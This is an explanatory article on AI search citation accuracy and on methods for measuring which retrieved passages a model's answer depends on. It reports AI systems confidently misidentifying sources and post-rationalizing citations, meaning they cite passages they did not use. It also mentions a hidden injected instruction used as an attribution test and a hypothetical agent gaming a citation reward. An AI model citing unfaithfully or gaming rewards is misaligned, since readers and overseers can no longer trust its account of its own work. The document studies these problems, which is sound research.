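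A working link can still lead to the wrong article. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. It published the results that March in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers, choosing passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original within the first three results. They gave every excerpt to each tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. The tools answered more than 60% of them incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses. Grok 3 gave links to error pages in 154 of its 200 citations.

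The researchers ran each query once and acknowledge that the task may not reflect how people normally use these tools. The task also measures something other than whether the linked page supports the quotation. Some tools linked to a copy of the article on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the publisher's page. Such a copy supports the quotation but doesn't help a publisher who wants credit or visitors.

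Two 2026 audits of AI Overviews directly examine whether the cited pages support the answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected 7,583 overviews from 55,393 trending searches run over 40 days in March and April. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims, did not address 7%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another over 1.4%. One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, while the cited text described a flyby.

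Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result in September with 3,611 health questions. Their classifier found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. It was stricter than human judges. They disagreed on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those only the humans found support. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. If these count as failures too, as they would under citation recall, the corrected share falls to about 40%.

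Much of the gap between 89% and 57% probably comes from what the researchers measured. Xu and colleagues used popular searches, over half of them about sports, whereas the health questions were often long and complicated. Xu and colleagues also split sentences into single facts and checked each fact against every page cited anywhere in the overview. Agnoli and colleagues checked whole statements against the pages cited for them, which is closer to what a reader does when clicking a link. The studies also used different judges. People agreed with the language model used by Xu and colleagues on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. A single figure for "the accuracy of AI citations" would mean little without these details.

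Better sources would not necessarily solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether the overview represented them correctly. A supported claim can also be false. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that four generative search engines cited AI-generated pages when answering questions about politics, health and the environment. If such a page contains an error, an answer that repeats the error still counts as supported.

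Physicians had written grading criteria for the questions, so Agnoli and colleagues could compare support with correctness, using GPT-4.1 to apply the criteria. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete than the rest (a rank correlation of 0.01, or 0.06 for short questions). Overviews without any citations earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2%. This may be because Gemini, the model behind the overviews, answers mostly from its weights, or because the system finds the citations after writing the answer. The sources may also be out of date or at odds with medical consensus. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these possibilities with their data. To do so, they would have to compare Gemini's answers with and without the search step, which is a test of contribution.

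### Trust, clicks and checking

Citations influence readers whether or not they are correct. Agnoli and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues (2025), who found that people trust a model's responses more when they come with citations. Which source is cited may also matter. In a report quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, the BBC says audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even if the answer is wrong.

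Few people seem to open the links. According to Agnoli and colleagues, Chapekis and Lieb (2025) of the Pew Research Center found that people who see an AI summary click on ordinary results less often and rarely check the summary against its sources. Xu and colleagues describe a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. That figure covers clicks on the results below the overview, not on the citations inside it, so it is only indirect evidence about checking. If citations raise trust and few readers follow them, many bad citations will be as persuasive as good ones.

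Readers who follow a citation can check the claim without knowing anything about the model, including its weights, its training data or what it searched for. The developer can keep all of these secret, or replace the model the next day, and the page will support the claim as well as before. Two people who disagree about a citation can settle the matter by reading the same paragraph. Because citations can be checked this way, outside researchers were able to audit AI Overviews. A source's influence on the model is much harder to examine from outside, particularly when the source is a training document.

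This is more useful when it requires less reading. Hirsch and colleagues propose letting readers highlight the words they doubt, so that the system can find the few relevant source passages. In their tests, this greatly reduced how much source text readers had to read. Reducing the reading matters more with research agents, whose reports can cite a hundred pages. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that each important claim should link to specific evidence, and that the links should reveal contradictions between sources. It argues that a log of the agent's searches is not enough, because the log may list every page the agent opened without showing which ones support a given claim.

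## Measuring which retrieved passages an answer depends on

To find out whether a passage contributed to an answer, an experimenter removes some of the passages from the prompt, runs the model again and measures how much less likely the original answer has become. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this task context attribution in *ContextCite*.

### One answer, four prompts

In each run, a program feeds the model the original answer token by token and records the probability that the model gives each token. The product of these probabilities is *v*(*S*), the probability of the original answer when the set *S* of passages is in the prompt. The runs are comparable because they all use the same answer, instead of having the model write a new one each time. The product becomes tiny for long answers, so researchers usually use its logarithm.

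Suppose that the Moon question gives these results. The figures are invented.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "3,475 kilometers" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.94 |
| B only | 0.93 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

This model half-remembers the diameter and becomes nearly certain once it sees either passage.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest score for a passage is the drop in probability when that passage alone is missing. With *D* as the full set of passages, the score for passage *i* is

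$$\text{LOO}_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Passage A scores 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, and passage B scores 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. Each score correctly predicts the effect of deleting that passage and keeping the other. A developer who wants a shorter prompt could safely drop either one.

These scores understate how much the answer depends on the passages. They sum to 0.03, but deleting both passages lowers the answer's probability by 0.75. Each passage looks unimportant because the other supplies the same information. This is common in RAG because a search program picks passages that match the same question, so it often returns several that say the same thing.

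### Shapley values for passages

The Shapley value, the averaging rule behind SHAP, deals with redundancy by also considering prompts in which the other passage is absent. With two passages there are only two orders to average over:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A,B) - v(B)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.74) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.02) = 0.38$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(B) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A,B) - v(A)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.73) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.01) = 0.37$$

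The scores sum to 0.75, the total effect of the two passages. A's score of 0.38 is its share of the credit for that effect, and no single deletion from the full prompt would change the probability by that much. Dividing credit is useful for deciding how much to pay publishers. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies the rule to the documents used to write a summary, partly because the rule gives equal credit to documents that contribute equally and none to a document that adds nothing.

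Shapley values have a blind spot of their own. Suppose that A gave the Moon's diameter only as a fraction of Earth's, and B gave only Earth's diameter. The model would need both, so the probability might be 0.95 with both and 0.20 in the other three cases. The Shapley values would then be 0.375 each, almost the same as when either passage was enough. Leave-one-out would give 0.75 each, so it helps to look at both kinds of score. A more direct check is the interaction between the passages:

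$$v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

This is −0.72 for the redundant passages and +0.75 for the passages that the model needs together.

Computing exact Shapley values also takes many more model runs than leave-one-out. With ten passages, leave-one-out needs 11 runs, one with the full prompt and one with each passage removed. Exact Shapley values need a run for every subset of the passages, which is 1,024 runs. A long document split into sentences has far too many subsets to run.

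### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the idea behind LIME to the prompt. Their method, ContextCite, estimates scores from a sample of subsets in four steps:

1. It splits the context into *d* sources, usually sentences.
2. It draws *n* random ablations. Each is a row *v* of ones and zeros recording which sources stay, and each source has an even chance of staying.
3. It computes the probability *f*(*v*) of the original answer under each ablation and converts it to log-odds, *g*(*v*) = log[*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))].
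4. It fits a linear function to the results by solving

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

The weight *w*ⱼ is the score of source *j*. Log-odds suit a linear function because they have no upper or lower limit, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes small weights to exactly zero. This makes sense because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, even when the context contains many. The penalty also reduces the number of runs needed. In one of their examples, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

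Fitting the four Moon results without the penalty gives a weight of 2.25 for A and 2.08 for B, so ContextCite would also identify both passages as important. But the fit is poor. It predicts a probability of 0.39 with neither passage and 0.98 with both, when the true values are 0.20 and 0.95. A linear function has to give A the same effect whether or not B is present, which is wrong for redundant passages. The linear function was accurate in the Antarctica example because the two sentences that mattered had roughly additive effects on the log-odds.

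### Testing the scores

Researchers have no record of which passages a model used, so they test the scores by removing more text. One test removes the *k* highest-scoring sources and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls. Another removes random sets of sources and checks whether the scores predict which removals lower the log-probability most. The result, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is a rank correlation, where 1 means the scores put the removals in exactly the right order.

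Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarisation datasets. ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat leave-one-out, semantic similarity, and scores based on the model's gradients or attention. Attention-based scores, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

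In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) repeated these tests on newer models. On Qwen3-32B, ContextCite had an LDS of 0.90, 0.77 and 0.85 on the same three datasets. They also point out that the tests are partly circular, because ContextCite fits a function to the effects of random removals and the LDS measures how well a method predicts such effects. Leave-one-out has a similar advantage when a test removes only the top source.

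Trinh and colleagues instead checked whether the model still answered multiple-choice cybersecurity questions correctly. On Qwen3-32B, the segment that ContextCite ranked highest alone recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing it lost only 7% of that gain, which suggests that other segments contained much the same information. TracLLM, another removal-based method, did best in seven of nine comparisons, so the choice of test can change which method looks best.

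Some tests have a known right answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid in the context an instruction that took over the model's response, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that ContextCite can find a single dominant cause. The problem is usually harder in RAG systems, where several documents each matter somewhat.

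### How few runs are enough

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how well cheaper methods approximate exact Shapley values for documents. They took 100 questions from each of two datasets and paired each question with ten documents, of which five were relevant. Ten documents are few enough to run all 1,024 subsets. They also tried every possible group of *k* documents to find the group whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the answer. They then counted how many of those documents each method had ranked in its top *k*. These are the results for the model Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

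| Method | Sampled or required runs | Share found, *k* = 2 | Share found, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Kernel SHAP and ContextCite come close to the exact Shapley values with a tenth of the runs, and lose little accuracy with 32 runs. Leave-one-out is much worse, and at *k* = 5 it is not far above chance. Llama 8B and Qwen 3B showed the same pattern. Even exact Shapley values missed about a fifth of the documents. Nematov and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between documents that a single score per document cannot fully capture.

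Nematov and colleagues examined these dependencies with questions about invented places, which no model could answer from memory. In one case, two documents both described the traditional greeting in "Blimpton", and whichever came first in the prompt got the higher score. They call this position bias. But the model's answer changed with the order too, repeating the wording of the first document each time. Since the method scores the exact words of the answer, the higher score may correctly identify the document the model copied.

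Another question was about the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. One document named Lyra Vael as the most popular actor, and another gave her salary. Every method gave most of the credit to the salary document. Nematov and colleagues regard this as a failure, because answering properly requires both documents. But if neither document had helped without the other, their exact Shapley values would have been equal. The unequal scores suggest that the model could often guess the answer from the salary document alone, since it names an actor and a large sum. If so, the methods were not wrong to give that document more credit.

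Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, used similar scores to compare the documents a search program ranks highly with those the model uses. They adapted Kernel SHAP to score each document's effect on each token, using at most ten runs per document. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B with two search programs. The search program's top-ranked document was not among the three documents that most influenced the model in 16% to 77.5% of questions, depending on the dataset and the combination of model and search program.

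The highest rates came from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Models may already know many of these answers, which would make all the scores small and their order mostly noise. Randl and colleagues also used short documents, averaging 50 to 90 words. They warn that the method may still require too much computation to monitor very large systems as they run.

Some methods reduce the computation needed. In *TextGenSHAP*, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues report using techniques specific to language models to compute Shapley explanations within seconds for documents, and in minutes instead of hours for individual tokens. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids repeatedly removing sources by scoring once how well each source supports each key point of the answer, then using those scores to divide the credit exactly. The resulting shares may be a fair basis for paying publishers, but because they are based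 on support, a source could get credit for a point that the model took from elsewhere.

### Reading the model's gradients

Someone with access to the model's weights can look for influential passages without running many altered prompts. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that does this in two steps.

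It begins by finding the parts of the answer that depend on the context at all. For each answer token, it compares the model's predictions with and without the retrieved documents, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$m_i = \text{KL}\bigl(P^{\,i}_{\text{with context}} \,\|\, P^{\,i}_{\text{without context}}\bigr)$$

It keeps the tokens whose *m*ᵢ exceeds a cut-off, such as one standard deviation above the average for that answer. In "The Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometers", it would probably keep "3,475" and discard "is".

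For each token it keeps, MIRAGE then looks for the words in the context that made the model prefer it. Suppose that without the passages the model would have written "3,474". MIRAGE computes the gradient of the difference between the two probabilities with respect to each context token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model:

$$a_j = \bigl\lVert \nabla_j \bigl(p(\text{3,475}) - p(\text{3,474})\bigr) \bigr\rVert$$

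A large value means that a small change to token *j* would shift the balance between the two figures. MIRAGE cites the documents that contain the tokens with the highest values.

Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on 1,144 examples in five languages, with answers from a small multilingual model. MIRAGE's citations matched human labels in 83.4% of cases on average, and in 86.7% after the cut-off was tuned on 142 labelled examples. An entailment classifier with 11 billion weights reached 84.2% when everything was first translated into English, and 68.0% otherwise. MIRAGE therefore did about as well without a second large model. But people had labelled whether a document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it. A perfect measure of contribution would sometimes differ from their labels, so these results can't establish how faithful MIRAGE is.

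Gradients also measure the effect of small changes, not of removing a whole passage. If passages A and B each make the model nearly certain of its answer, a small change to either may have little effect. Leave-one-out has the same problem. MIRAGE partly avoids it by comparing context tokens' values with each other, so it can cite a passage whose values are all low if other passages' values are lower.

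### Training a model to cite by ablation

Both approaches add work after the model has answered. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, instead used ablation to train a model to write better citations in the first place. For a statement *r*, a context *C* and a set *E* of cited sentences, they measure whether the citation is necessary and whether it is sufficient:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E) \qquad \text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

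The drop is large if the statement becomes unlikely without the cited sentences. The hold is high if the statement stays likely with only those sentences. Adding the two gives the reward

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

In the Moon example, citing both passages gives a reward of log(0.95/0.20) = 1.56. Citing only A gives log(0.94/0.93) = 0.01, because B remains in the context and keeps the answer likely. The reward therefore encourages the model to cite every redundant source, even though a reader needs only one to check the diameter.

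The system samples ten possible citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues then trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. Because the better citations tended to be longer, the researchers padded short originals with random nearby sentences so that the model wouldn't just learn to cite more text.

Training started from an 8-billion-weight model that had already been trained to cite. It raised the model's F1 score from 73.8 to 77.9 on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark where GPT-4o judges whether citations support long answers. Sampling and selecting citations as well raised the score to 79.1. ContextCite, applied to Llama-3.1-8B, scored 64.3 with 32 ablations and 68.9 with 256. Choosing citations for their effect on the model therefore also made them better evidence for readers, at least in GPT-4o's judgment. Once trained,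 the model writes its citations without running any ablations, so they are predictions of what an ablation would show and have not been tested for the answer being read.

### What a score depends on

Each score applies only to one answer and one prompt. If the search program added a third passage with the same figure, the Shapley value of A would fall from 0.38 to roughly 0.25, even though A and the answer had not changed. A low score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content in training. Trinh and colleagues found removal-based scores close to useless for telling whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the context.

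The result also depends on what replaces the removed text. ContextCite deletes the text, which can damage the sentences that remain. If one sentence introduces the Moon and the next says "It is 3,475 kilometers across", deleting the introduction leaves "It" with nothing to refer to, so the method counts the introduction as a source of the figure. Other methods insert a placeholder or have a language model write a substitute. Changing the diameter in A to a wrong number is a different test, because A would then contradict B.

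The method can also underestimate a passage's influence on a long answer, because it scores each statement with the earlier part of the answer left in place. Suppose the model takes the Moon's radius from A and writes "The Moon's radius is 1,737.5 kilometers, so its diameter is 3,475 kilometers". Removing A barely affects the second half's score, because the first half still gives the radius. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tries to recover this indirect influence by tracing it from the prompt through earlier parts of the answer.

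Most of these methods need token probabilities, which a commercial service may withhold. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a method designed for services that return only text. MExGen has the model answer each altered prompt and scores how similar the new answer is to the original, for example with an entailment classifier or by comparing embeddings. The choice of measure matters because some barely distinguish "3,474 kilometers" from "3,475 kilometers". In tests on summarisation and question answering, some of these text-only scores gave explanations close to those based on probabilities.

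MExGen limits the number of model runs by scoring whole sentences or paragraphs first, then splitting only the important ones into phrases or words. It also uses scoring methods whose number of runs grows linearly with the number of pieces. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest about ten runs per piece for their version of LIME, while standard LIME uses thousands of runs by default.

One could also estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Telling 0.95 from 0.20 would take a few runs of each prompt, but telling 0.95 from 0.93 with reasonable confidence would take more than 1,000.

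## Whether a model used the passage it cites

ContextCite and similar methods rank passages by their effect on an answer, but readers usually see only the citation the model wrote, which may point to a passage that had no effect on the answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the cited document is in the context, supports the statement, and causally affected the statement. Suppose a model has two documents in its prompt and answers that Germany's capital is Berlin. Document 1 names Berlin as the capital, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. A citation to document 1 is faithful if the model got the answer there, but post-rationalized if the model answered from memory and then found a document that agreed. The model might also cite document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

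This definition requires more than contribution, because a passage the model misread can cause an answer without supporting it. It also doesn't specify how large the effect must be. In the Moon example, removing A alone barely changes the probability of the answer, but removing both A and B lowers it greatly. Whether A "affected" the answer therefore depends on which comparison one makes.

Wallat and colleagues call their definition somewhat abstract and derive two more concrete requirements from it. If someone changes the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, the model should either give a different answer or reach the same answer another way, for instance from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer doesn't change, the citation shouldn't change either. Researchers have based tests on both requirements.

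### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested the requirement about irrelevant documents on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from Natural Questions using five retrieved passages, and attaches citations to short phrases in its answer.
2. The researchers copy one of those phrases, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
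3. They run the model again and check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

An unrelated passage that merely ends with the words "Emperor penguin" provides no evidence about penguins. Wallat and colleagues therefore took a citation to such a passage as a sign that the model had written its answer first and then looked for a source with matching words.

The copied phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. Among those answers, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the researchers had picked it at random, 57% when the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had earlier cited it for something else.

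The experiment does not fully support the abstract's statement that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation under one condition, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so it may have cited both the genuine source and the planted one.

### Heath Ledger and the cartoon

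In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original one.

One of Khan and Bhuyan's questions was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

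They also added a control that the original test lacked. Changing a prompt may move citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they ran the model on the same passages without those words and subtracted:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{nothing planted})$$

If the model had not cited a retrieved passage for the claim, the second term is zero by design, because deleting the planted words restores the original prompt. The model then gives its original answer again, since it always picked its most probable token. When the researchers swapped in a passage from another question, without any planted words, the model cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

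The control matters much more when the answer already cited the altered passage elsewhere. Counting citations to that passage anywhere in the new answer gives a rate of 79% to 90% with the planted words. The rate without them is 100%, because the researchers picked passages that the answer already cited. When they counted only citations for the sentence in question, planting the words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations attached to the copied phrase, so this problem probably doesn't explain their 55%.

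The main results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct come from planting words in retrieved passages that the model had not cited for the claim:

| Question set | Claims tested | Cited the altered passage | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 371 | 52 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 29 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | 433 | 64 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 25 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

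The first three sets use Wikipedia passages. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which difference explains its low rate. They say that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based questions, but these rates have the same limitation as the 57%. A model that never follows a planted phrase could still post-rationalize its ordinary citations, and a model that does follow one could have cited the right passage faithfully the first time.

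It is also unclear whether the new citation is wrong. Once the researchers have planted the words, the altered passage does contain part of the claim. The prompt told the model to answer using only the numbered passages, so citing a passage that contains the answer's wording might count as following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves and say that checking a sample of cases by hand would help to settle it, but they haven't done so.

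The objection is weak when the planted words contain almost no information. "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't name a role or a film, and a careful reader would choose the article about Ledger. The objection is stronger when the claim is so short that four words contain most of it. Calling the new citation unfaithful is also a problem because nobody measured what the second answer depended on. That answer begins with the four words planted in passage 4, so the model may have copied them from there. That is less likely because its first answer began the same way before they were planted, but only removing passages from the second prompt would test it.

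The planting test therefore gives good evidence that a few matching words can redirect a citation, even when the prompt contains a better source. This weakens the case for treating a citation as a record of where an answer came from. The test doesn't measure how often citations in ordinary use point to passages that the model ignored.

### Training for correct answers

Developers increasingly train search agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In the version Khan and Bhuyan studied, the reward comes from checking the final answer against a reference. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three agents that other researchers had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Because all four models started from the same weights, their original training cannot explain differences in their citations.

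None of the agents showed a detectable improvement. On Natural Questions, the rates were 12.8% for Search-R1, 14.1% for ReSearch and 14.7% for R-Search, compared with 14.0% for the original model. The only statistically significant change was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, with a rate of 5.9%, 3 points above the original model. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward for the answer.

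However, the study would probably have missed a moderate improvement. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, half the original rate on Natural Questions. For Search-R1 on that set, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The agents had also learned to run several searches themselves, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 replied that it didn't know to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

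Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to the reward and penalizing the agent whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would require no human or model to judge the citations. But an agent could learn to avoid the penalty by ignoring fragments at the ends of passages. SelfCite's reward would be harder to game this way, because it measures how the statement's probability changes when the cited sentences are removed.

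### Changing the value in the passages

The other requirement concerns changes to the cited information itself. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test it with a method they call counterfactual value substitution:

1. They find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages.
2. They replace it everywhere in the passages with a false value.
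3. They ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, they label the claim contextual. If it repeats the original value, they label the claim parametric, meaning that it came from memory.

In one case, researchers changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two passages for it. In another, they changed the date of the first iPhone, and the model reported that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. That answer is false, but the citation correctly identifies where the model got the year.

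Abbas and colleagues ran this on 800 questions with each of six models. For two of the models, they also varied how far the false year was from the true one:

| Model | 2–5 years away | 18–40 years away (default) | 120–200 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | not tested | 1.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not tested | 6.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-3B | not tested | 8.3% | not tested |
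| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not tested | 15.7% | not tested |

These are the shares of classifiable claims for which the model repeated the original value. Memory seems to matter more in larger Qwen models, and Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models more often gave the memorised answer. Other factors matter too, since Llama-3.1-8B has nearly twice the rate of Qwen2.5-7B. The four models with more than 1.5 billion weights added a citation to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages.

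The rate for Qwen2.5-7B more than triples as the false year moves further from the true one, even though the questions and model stay the same. An implausible date apparently makes the model answer from memory. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence, and that rejecting an impossible date is good behaviour. They regard the 2–5 year setting as the closest to a fair test. Adding worked examples to the prompt also raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B repeated the original value, from 5.4% of claims with none to 12.6% with four.

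Their first results were much higher because they had edited the bodies of the passages but not the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might now give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the method counted this as memory. After the researchers edited the titles too and dropped cases where the question contained the value, the rate of answers counted as memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. They found the problem only because human judges disagreed with the automatic labels. Earlier studies that replaced names or values in passages may have made the same mistake.

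Some models' answers also cast doubt on the edited passages. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false year, 2029, and added that the dates in the passages seemed unusually high. In about a quarter of its cases, the answer included the false value, the true value and an objection to the source. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as contextual. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

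Even a perfectly edited prompt cannot show where the original answer came from. A model might read "1037" in the passage the first time, then reject "1866" the second time because it remembers the right date. Wallat and colleagues note that a model may fall back on memory after someone changes a faithfully cited document. The opposite error can occur if a model answers from memory when the passages agree with what it remembers, but follows the passages when they disagree. The rates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often a model cites a passage that it didn't use.

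### Why the entailment check failed

Abbas and colleagues then looked for a score that could identify claims from memory without asking the question again. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen claim from memory gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen one from the passages. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

| Score | AUROC |
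|---|---|
| Change in the model's certainty at the disputed value, with and without passages | 0.79 |
| The same kind of comparison using the likelihood of the whole sentence | 0.67 |
| Largest leave-one-out score | 0.61 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.51 |
| ContextCite, on Qwen2.5-7B only | 0.507 |

All but the last are averages over the six models.

The entailment classifier did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues call this a structural failure. In their view, a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written, so any check for support will pass. Their explanation is right in principle for ordinary prompts, where the passages usually agree with the model's memory.

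But the experiment tested something different, because the classifier received the edited passages, which contradicted the claims from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 cases labelled parametric, compared with 96.5% of contextual claims with citations. A program that searched the cited passage for the claimed value would therefore have had an AUROC of about 0.98. The citations in the parametric cases did not support their claims, so a competent check for support should have caught them.

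The classifier's scores suggest that it was poor at this task. Its average score for whether the cited passage entailed the claim was 0.329 for claims from memory, which the passages contradicted, but only 0.214 for claims that nearly always matched their passages. General knowledge may have influenced the scores, since a true date is more plausible than a false one regardless of the passage.

Abbas and colleagues tried three more entailment classifiers, which had AUROCs between 0.415 and 0.650, and take this as evidence that the problem is not a weak verifier. But all four classifiers come from two related families of fairly small models, so they may share the same weakness. A better test would use a stronger judge on the edited passages. If it found the contradictions, as it should, ordinary prompts would still have a structural problem, but this experiment would not be evidence for it.

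### What the model knew and what it used

The best score in the table compares two runs of the model on the same answer, one with the retrieved passages and one without. At the point where the disputed value appears, it measures the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when it is unsure:

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{without passages}} - H_{\text{with passages}} \qquad\text{where}\qquad H = -\sum_{w} p(w)\log p(w)$$

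The sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary. Δ*H* is large when the passages make an uncertain prediction much more certain, and small when the prediction was already nearly certain without them, which suggests that the model answered from memory. Measuring Δ*H* over the whole sentence works less well because most of its words don't depend on the disputed fact.

ContextCite's result of 0.507 (95% interval 0.413 to 0.605) comes from one model with 35 claims from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute the poor result to redundancy, which makes the effect of a deletion small wherever the answer came from. ContextCite's developers did not design it to detect answers from memory, so the result doesn't contradict its success at predicting the effects of deletions.

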